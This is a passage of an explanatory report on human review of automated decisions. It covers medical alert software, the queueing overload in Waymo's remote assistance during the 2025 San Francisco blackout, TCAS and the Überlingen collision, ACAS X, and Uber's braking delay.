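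Newer studies mostly confirm that the software saves time. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* combined 12 studies with 15,595 patients and found that the time from arrival to thrombectomy fell by half a standard deviation. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment among 222 patients at one hospital.

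The gain may be greater when patients have to move between hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study by Field and colleagues (2023) in which transfers to a specialist stroke centre became 37 minutes faster and treatment at the centre began 15 minutes sooner. But both this study and the one by Akhter and colleagues compared patients before and after the software was introduced, so other improvements may explain part of the gain. One of Akhter's co-authors worked for Viz.ai.

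### Sepsis alerts that wait for a clinician

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs, usually leaves more time for treatment decisions than a stroke or a cardiac arrest. Hospital software scans patients' records for signs of it, and a clinician then decides whether to start treatment. Detecting sepsis hours early helps the patient only once somebody acts on the alert.

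One of the best-studied programs is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which Johns Hopkins University developed. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation within one hour for 53 percent of the alerts and within three hours for 73 percent, but never entered one for 11 percent. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated.

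Clinicians' feedback led the developers to change the version at one hospital so that it raised an alert only after a sign of organ damage. This delays some alerts but should make them more credible. If clinicians then respond to an alert an hour faster, patients may get treatment earlier even though the alert came later.

According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Adams and colleagues found that deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients also got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. The size of the effect is uncertain because clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. Quick responses may have been more common on well-staffed wards, where survival would be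 better anyway, or for patients who were obviously very ill, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

A randomised trial in Thailand gives better evidence about speed. In the group with alerts from a machine-learning model, 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 percent under usual care. The review that describes this trial, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of eleven studies measured how patients were treated or how they fared after an alert system went into use. The others measured only how well the models predicted sepsis.

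*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies and estimated that sepsis alerts reduce the risk of death by 29 percent. Only six of the studies were randomised trials. The calculation started from the results of the other 30 and updated them with the trials, so any bias in those weaker studies carries over into the estimate. The benefit was smallest in intensive care, perhaps because staff there already watch patients closely. The reduction there was 10 percent and not statistically significant.

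An alert can also be accurate but too late to help. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, discusses a widely used sepsis model from the medical-records company Epic. The model's reported accuracy was 87 percent. It fell to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's success apparently came from patients whose doctors were already looking for sepsis, and an alert saves those patients little or no time.

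False alarms can make clinicians less likely to respond to alerts. In an independent test, Epic's sepsis model caught 33 percent of cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each true one. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians evaluated most alerts from TREWS, another sepsis warning system, perhaps partly because they rejected fewer than two for each one they confirmed.

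### ChatCPR

An AI system could also give the resuscitation instructions itself. A 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* introduced ChatCPR, an open-source AI agent that guides a bystander through CPR. According to UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, it scored 100 percent on checklists based on CPR guidelines in simulated emergencies. When tested on recordings of past emergency calls, it scored between 99 and 100 percent, significantly better than the dispatchers who had taken those calls.

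ChatCPR addresses the stage where Copenhagen had its largest gap, between recognising an arrest and starting CPR. But the callers in the recordings were answering a human dispatcher, and nobody was acting on ChatCPR's instructions. A checklist can show that the instructions were complete and correct, but not that a frightened person would understand them, put the phone down and press hard enough on the patient's chest. Software written to follow a guideline also has an advantage on a checklist based on that guideline.

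UC San Diego says that ChatCPR is meant to support dispatchers, not replace them, and that it still needs real-world trials, safeguards and legal clarity. In a live trial, researchers would have to measure how soon callers start compressions and how well they perform them, including callers who are panicking, speak another language or can't easily reach the patient. They would also have to count the people who received compressions they didn't need, time ChatCPR's slowest replies as well as its average ones, and test whether a dispatcher can take over mid-call without interrupting the compressions.

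The trial should ultimately show whether more patients survive without serious brain damage, which would require a very large trial. If ChatCPR raised survival from 10 to 12 percent, researchers would need about 3,800 arrests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Copenhagen alone would need more than eight years to fill both groups at the rate in the 2014 recordings, 918 eligible arrests a year. A smaller trial could measure the time to the first compression, but it would not establish whether more patients survive.

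## What happens when requests for human review outrun the reviewers

A program like ChatCPR can hand over to a dispatcher only if one is free. Any system that passes doubtful cases to people has the same limit. On an ordinary day, requests come from unrelated events and arrive at different times, so a small staff can keep up. But a power cut or a flood can produce hundreds of requests within minutes.

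### How the queue grows

Suppose twenty reviewers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 a minute, so they easily keep up when 24 arrive each minute. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 15 minutes. The reviewers are working as fast as before, and their answers may be just as good, but many come too late.

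The queue also outlasts the surge. If the surge ends after half an hour and requests fall back to 24 a minute, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 16 a minute and need about 37 more minutes to clear it. By then, 2,700 requests have arrived since the surge began, 900 of them after it ended. The average wait for all 2,700 is about seven and a half minutes.

Waits become long even before the reviewers reach full capacity. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out the standard formula for telephone exchanges:

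$$W = P_b \cdot \frac{s}{c-a}$$

*W* is the average wait, $P_b$ the probability that every reviewer is busy, *s* the average time per answer, *c* the number of reviewers and *a* the average number who are busy. As *a* approaches *c*, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and the wait shoots up. For the twenty reviewers, if requests arrive at random and answering times vary widely around 30 seconds, the long-run averages are:

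| Requests a minute | Reviewers' time in use | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60% | 2% | 0.1 s |
| 32 | 80% | 26% | 2 s |
| 36 | 90% | 55% | 8 s |
| 38 | 95% | 76% | 23 s |
| 39 | 97.5% | 87% | 52 s |

Requests that arrive at random come in clusters, and reviewers can't use a quiet minute to answer requests that haven't arrived yet. They can clear a backlog of 20 requests in 75 seconds when 24 new ones arrive each minute, but they need 20 minutes when 39 arrive each minute.

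In the earlier expected-loss example, a 37-second wait cancelled the benefit of a review. If the same losses applied here, the average review would stop being worth the wait at between 38 and 39 requests a minute, a rate at which the reviewers still appear to be coping.

A manager who plans from ordinary days can easily miss this danger. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 sends a request for help about once every two hours, reviewers receive about 24 requests a minute. If a blackout causes 800 of those cars to send one every 19 minutes, the total rises to about 60 a minute, even though most of the fleet is operating normally. A car waiting for help sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing once much of the fleet is stopped and waiting.

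### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a *remote assistant*, a person in an operations centre, to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. The assistant only advises the car's software, which does the driving.

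Most of the times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) filed one, and SFMTA filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), prepared with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The start time of the main outage comes from Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and the mayor's message from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

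| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signal outages appear. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours, according to the company. |
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins. It peaks about two hours later. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers start phoning its hotline for first responders. |
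| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff phone Waymo to have that car moved. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and repeats the message at 5:37. |
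| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher phones Waymo because one of its cars is blocking a fire unit on Grant Avenue. At 5:53, the dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief about a blocked fire truck. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff phone again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. |
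| Sunday afternoon | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out. |

The overloaded queue explains the evening's problems better than the afternoon's. A car was already in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, said at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

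### Counting the stoppages

The cars got across most of the dark junctions. Waymo's account of the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the company also recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds that leaves the car unable to proceed without outside help.

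The figure of more than 1,500 counts stoppages, not cars. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, an average of nearly two stoppages per car, so some cars must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both mistakenly refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis.

Not every stoppage happened at a dark signal. Waymo's count includes stops for traffic jams and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and the company says it can't always tell from the data whether a car needed help. Even if every stoppage had been at a dark signal, about three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have gone ahead without a two-minute stop.

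More than 96 percent of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two cars. City records show responders moving cars in at least four incidents, and SFMTA thinks the true number is higher because emergency crews put their main duties before paperwork.

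The city lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The count doesn't show how much harm the stoppages did, since a two-minute stop counts the same as a one-hour stop. The city also can't say how much of the day's disruption came from the cars and how much from the blackout itself.

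### The second queue

The hotline trouble took up time that already overloaded dispatchers could have spent on other callers and on crews on the street. San Francisco's 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, about 40 percent more than usual. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., its dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline. These took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

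But thirty-one calls in five hours is a light load. Even if the dispatchers had spent the whole two hours and 36 minutes talking, Erlang's formula suggests that three people with no other work could have answered nearly all the calls immediately. Real calls come in clusters, and police or fire crews may also have been phoning, so Waymo might have needed a few more people. Even so, the city's dispatchers alone can't have overwhelmed a properly staffed line. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for both the slow hotline and the stopped cars, which suggests that the two services shared staff.

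### Bad luck or bad management

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked in smaller outages. At the hearing, its staff said the company hadn't paused the service sooner because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, and because the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

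Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, saw a failure of operational management. The evidence mostly supports him. Dark traffic signals had appeared about five hours before the surge, but Waymo added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about them only afterwards. Waymo had also received a warning about the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting effective help. It dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

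Waymo's caution at the junctions was easier to defend. A car that wrongly drives into a dark junction could kill someone, while one that waits a few seconds for an answer does little harm. Waymo's mistake was letting the wait grow without limit. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, conceded at the hearing that it "did not perform well".

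Outsiders still lack the figures needed to reconstruct the queue. In January, Waymo refused to give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline of the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the stoppage count three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote assistants it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

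### The people who answer the cars

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. In a reply dated 17 February, Waymo said it had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. That works out to about 43 cars per assistant. Waymo also said that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies.

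These figures don't explain the backlog. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment, and 70 assistants had each taken ten seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about two minutes. The delays in December were evidently longer, so there must have been fewer assistants available, slower answers, or many repeated requests. Perhaps only some of the assistants could help, because Waymo certifies them separately for each type of request and they also serve other cities. The number of requests would narrow this down, but Waymo treats it as confidential. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

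Markey's office put more weight on connection delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its foreign ones. An extra tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it makes no practical difference to a car that has been waiting for minutes. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood also questioned the reliance on staff in the Philippines, and Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had played no part in the December problems. Jain is probably right about the delay, but that doesn't settle whether staff abroad know American road rules well enough. Waymo trains them in local rules but requires only a Philippine driving licence.

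In a 13 February filing with the CPUC, Tesla (2026) used the blackout to argue for basing remote staff in the United States. It claimed that they would have better connections and know local roads better, but didn't say how many operators it had or how quickly they responded. It also pointed out that its cars in San Francisco completed all their rides on the day of the blackout. Those cars had human drivers, so their record doesn't show how a driverless Tesla fleet would have performed.

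In a letter to Markey on 26 March, Tesla said that its operators can, as a last resort, drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. This could clear a street without the wait for a recovery crew. But driving a car probably takes an operator longer than answering a request for guidance, so a company that relied on remote driving in a blackout might need more staff.

### Five ways to shorten the wait

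The invented queue gives a rough comparison of the remedies. In each row, 20 reviewers are on duty at the start, and without a remedy, 60 requests a minute would arrive for half an hour.

| Remedy | Waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Cars ask 40 percent fewer questions from the start | About 5 | About 8 seconds |
| After 5 minutes, one ruling settles three-quarters of the requests | Almost none | Almost none |
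| Reviewers take the most urgent tenth first | 600 | About 2 seconds if urgent, 18 minutes if not |
| Ten more reviewers start after 15 minutes | 300 | 5 minutes |
| Half the fleet parks after 10 minutes and stops asking | Almost none | About a second |

Waymo's cars could request fewer confirmations by asking only when their confidence is lower, which means changing the deferral threshold. Any errors that remote assistants would have caught in the skipped requests would then go uncorrected, and Waymo hasn't published how many that is. But confirmation can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Fewer checks therefore might not increase mistakes overall, but only measurements could show whether they do.

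During a blackout, hundreds of cars send reviewers nearly the same question. Waymo can now answer it once for a whole region by marking it as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason the signals are dark. Jain said at the hearing that such cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

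A ruling deserves a more careful review than a single request because a wrong one would repeat the same mistake across the city. In the invented queue, a reviewer who spends five minutes on a ruling could have answered ten ordinary requests in that time, but the ruling removes 45 requests every minute. It should expire when the power returns, and cars still need to request human review of anything unusual, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

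**Prioritizing requests by urgency** doesn't shorten the queue, but it can get a car out of an ambulance's way sooner. It's hard to know which requests are urgent, though. A car waiting at a junction may not detect that an ambulance is stuck behind it, and in December the dispatchers who did know were on hold. Waymo says it has since created a form of triage. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but Cooper couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

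**Reserve staff.** Extra reviewers help only once they start work, and by then the backlog may be large. The ten reviewers in the table only stop the queue from growing, while twenty would clear it in another 15 minutes. Waymo told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but wouldn't give numbers.

**Early withdrawal.** Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. This ties fleet size to the number of people who can support it, whatever caused the surge. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend service after requests rose sharply. By then, many cars had to cross dark junctions to get home, and the city received most of its reports after the suspension. Parking cars nearby first avoids some of these problems. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in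 waves.

A single ruling seems the best first response to a blackout, because it removes most of the requests without taking cars off the road. It would help little in an earthquake, where each car might face a different obstacle, so the fleet would have to shrink early. Requests that involve first responders should always go to the front of the queue, since this delays the others little as long as such requests are few.

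The company also has to decide what a car does when nobody answers, since there is no driver inside to take over. Waymo's cars waited where they were. Standing still may protect the passenger and the cross traffic, but a car that blocks an ambulance is not in a safe state. It would often be better to limit the wait, so that the car pulls over while it can still reach the kerb. Waymo says its cars can pull over if they lose their connection to the assistants, but in December the cars were still connected and the assistants were busy.

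### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to clear the area

California had passed a law on some of these problems before the blackout. AB 1777, from 2024, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. It also lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay out. In 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that also cover answering responders and clearing emergency zones.

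Waymo would have missed both limits by a wide margin in December. The dispatcher who phoned about the fire on Grant Avenue was still on hold after ten minutes. By then, 21 minutes had passed since the city's first message to avoid the area.

But San Francisco's fire department says that remote staff sometimes can't move a car even after they answer the phone. City staff first phoned about the blocked ambulance at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a Waymo crew would arrive. The two-minute limit has a similar weakness, because it applies only to the company's instruction. The car may still have to cross a dark junction to obey it, and may stop to request confirmation.

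San Francisco therefore wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. SFMTA asked the CPUC to make companies consult local agencies on these plans, test them in joint exercises, and tell cities how many stoppages occurred, where, and how long they lasted. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the CPUC's current rulemaking needed to address, because Waymo had already identified improvements.

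The city's proposal would give better evidence of readiness than Waymo's assurances. An exercise could send the remote staff several hundred simulated requests in a few minutes, while the hotline is also ringing, and measure how long the last request waits. The company could then work out how many cars its staff can support in a blackout, which may be far fewer than on an ordinary Saturday.

CPUC staff have asked for more detail in at least one case. Waymo had to supplement an application in May 2026 with procedures for keeping passengers safe during operational disruptions, according to an August letter from the CPUC (2026). Another state law, SB 1246, was signed on 30 September 2026 but does not take effect until July 2028.

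## Acting before a person can review: automatic action and handover

A robotaxi that needs help can usually stop and wait for a remote assistant, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a car about to hit somebody can't wait for a person to respond. Designers handle such cases in three main ways. The machine can give an order that a person carries out, act by itself, or keep control while it signals a person to take over.

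| Arrangement | Example | Time for the person | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine commands and the person obeys | Collision avoidance in airliners | 5 seconds to start the manoeuvre | The aircraft stays on its path |
| The machine acts alone | Automatic emergency braking | A short warning at most | The car brakes |
| The machine asks the person to take over | Automated lane keeping on motorways | Normally at least 10 seconds | The car stops |

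### How TCAS decides when to give an order

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it. About once a second, TCAS uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to work out how far away each one is and how fast the gap is closing, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation.

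TCAS measures danger in time, because a fast jet five miles away is more urgent than a slow light aircraft at the same distance. The simplest estimate of the time to closest approach is the distance *r* divided by the closing speed *v*. But two aircraft that drift together slowly could come very close while this estimate still gave them minutes. TCAS therefore uses

$$\tau = \frac{r - d^2/r}{v}$$

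where *d* is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles for orders above 20,000 feet. For two jets that approach head-on at a combined 900 knots, τ falls to 35 seconds when they are 8.9 miles apart, and *d* makes almost no difference. For two aircraft 1.2 miles apart that close at only 36 knots, simple division gives two minutes, but τ is just 19 seconds.

TCAS reacts when τ falls below a threshold and the two aircraft are at similar heights or about to be. It first gives a "traffic advisory", which warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready. It then gives a "resolution advisory", which is an order to climb, descend or level off. Pilots have to obey it even though it is called an advisory.

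| Altitude | Warning | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 feet above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 feet above ground to 5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s |

If an aircraft suddenly turns or climbs, the order may come much later than this, sometimes with no warning before it.

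TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by calculating where each would put the aircraft if the pilot reacted after five seconds and then changed height at 1,500 feet a minute. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and avoids making the two aircraft cross each other's height if it can. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

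Pilots must start the manoeuvre within five seconds. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the order, they have two and a half seconds.

These limits leave almost no time for a check. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft moves 25 feet up or down each second. A pilot at cruising altitude who gets an order 35 seconds ahead and reacts after five will climb or descend about 710 feet. TCAS aims for a gap of at least 600 feet there, so if the aircraft start at the same height and the other one doesn't move, the pilot has a little over four seconds to spare, which a call to the controller would use up.

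A quick look outside is no substitute for a TCAS order, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL, nobody can reliably tell during the event whether an order is needless. Most orders come in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, often because TCAS has no information that the autopilot is about to stop the climb. Pilots and controllers tend to regard these orders as a nuisance, but only an analysis of the data afterwards can show which ones were needless.

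### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
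| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew keeps descending | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports the TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
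| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, one man pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions.

Either instruction would probably have worked by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. EUROCONTROL warns that a crew that ignores or reverses a TCAS order can create a greater risk than having no TCAS.

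The rules had left room for the crews to disagree about how to respond to TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU found the international rules ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. But BFU itself argued that the design of TCAS allows crews only to follow its orders, according to FlightGlobal. Two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb.

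The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS priority, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The UK CAA's current text, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, tells pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A few cockpit warnings take priority over TCAS, including stall and ground proximity warnings.

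These rules leave one gap because the controller learns of the order only when a busy crew reports it. Some countries now send the order to the controller's screen automatically, but ICAO has no procedures for using that display.

Engineers also had to fix the software. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse an order that wasn't working, but not while they were within 100 feet of each other in altitude, as they were when both descended. Version 7.1 can reverse the order for the crew that is obeying if at least ten seconds have passed since the first order and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest. Eight more cases of the same fault occurred in European airspace in the five years after the collision. Europe didn't make version 7.1 compulsory until December 2015.

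Pilots still don't always obey TCAS orders. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) checked radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace and found that crews often flew the orders incorrectly. Some aircraft also operated with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings only. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) lists failure to follow an order among Europe's top five operational hazards. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

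Better training may help, but Airbus offers a more direct remedy, an autopilot function that carries out the order automatically. The pilots watch the manoeuvre and can take over if something is wrong.

### ACAS X and the value of waiting

TCAS uses fixed thresholds that must trigger alerts early enough for difficult cases, so it also alerts in many harmless ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. It replaces the thresholds with a large table that lists the best action for each situation. Designers assign penalties to a collision, to issuing an order, and to disruptive events such as reversing an order. They also estimate how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn. Computers then work out the best actions in advance, working backwards from the moment of closest approach.

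In an invented example, two aircraft are converging. A collision counts as a loss of 10,000 units, and an order to one of the aircraft counts as a loss of 10. In any five seconds, there is a 90 percent chance that the other aircraft levels off and the danger disappears. An order given 30 seconds before the aircraft would collide leaves a collision risk of 0.01 percent. The risk rises to 0.1 percent if the order is given at 25 seconds and to 3 percent at 20 seconds.

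| Situation | Expected cost of an order now | Expected cost of waiting five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds left | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 2 |
| 25 seconds left, still converging | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0.1 × (10 + 300) = 31 |

The best policy is to wait at 30 seconds and give the order at 25 if it is still needed. The overall collision risk is the same as with an order at 30 seconds (10 percent of 0.1 percent is 0.01 percent), but the crew is spared nine orders in ten.

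The result depends on the penalties the designers choose. If they raise the penalty for an order to 40 units, waiting has the lower total penalty at 25 seconds too (34 units against 50), although it raises the collision risk from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. A regulator who approves the table therefore also approves a judgement about how many needless orders are worth accepting to prevent a collision.

In flight, ACAS X estimates the aircraft's positions and speeds about once a second, allows for errors in its sensors, and looks up the best action, which may be to do nothing. EUROCONTROL expects it to improve safety and reduce needless orders. Designers rely mainly on simulated encounters for this, because real ones are too rare. Katz (2025) lists both TCAS and ACAS X as solutions that regulators have validated and accepted. Europe approved ACAS X for large aircraft in March 2025, but a month later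 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

### Uber's one-second delay

Emergency braking leaves less time than this, so the car brakes without waiting for the driver. Automatic braking has the same problem with false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

To avoid braking for false detections, Uber's test cars used the one-second verification pause described earlier. Uber's engineers called it "action suppression", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The idea was reasonable, because many false detections last only a moment and a short wait prevents needless emergency stops. ACAS X also waits when the danger may pass, but only while a later order would still work well. Uber's software waited a full second however little time remained, even in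 Tempe, where it had 1.2 seconds left.

A rough calculation shows how much difference the second made. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph), a pedestrian is 24 metres ahead, and the brakes respond instantly. Hard braking slows the car by 7 metres a second every second, and gentle braking by 3.

| Response | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Brake hard at once | 18 mph |
| Brake gently for one second while checking, then hard | 33 mph |
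| Wait one second, then brake hard | 41 mph |

A pedestrian is far more likely to survive the impact if the car brakes immediately than if it waits for the check to finish. Immediate braking would also delay the impact by about half a second, which might give the person time to step clear. Uber's limits on braking would have made the gain smaller. Gentle braking during the check is a useful compromise, since a false alarm then causes only a second of mild deceleration.

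The delay might have been acceptable if there had been another safeguard. The test car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off while its software was driving. The NTSB told the US Senate that Uber had not fully replaced these systems, and that this removed a layer of protection.

That left the operator to intervene. The NTSB's preliminary report, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) described it, said that Uber relied on her to do so but had not designed the system to alert her. Later articles in Smart Cities Dive and IEEE Spectrum describe an audible alert, but it came within the last 1.2 seconds before the crash. Even an attentive driver needs most of that time to react. An alert several seconds earlier, when the software first had trouble identifying the object, could have given her a real chance to respond.

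### Braking rules and false activations

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking in new cars, requires the car to warn the driver of a likely collision and to brake if the driver does not act. The car must be able to brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*), but the tests that require it to avoid another vehicle completely only go up to about 62 mph.

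The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the automatic emergency braking standard in May 2024 and corrected it that November (Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, because 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light in preliminary tests (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite that title, the change is still a proposal, open to comment for 60 days after publication.

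Delaying the stricter braking standard also risks lives. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 362 lives a year (Boigon, 2024, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say*). Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so a two-year extension would lose only the additional benefit of the stricter standard. Perez quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the extension unnecessary and dangerous.

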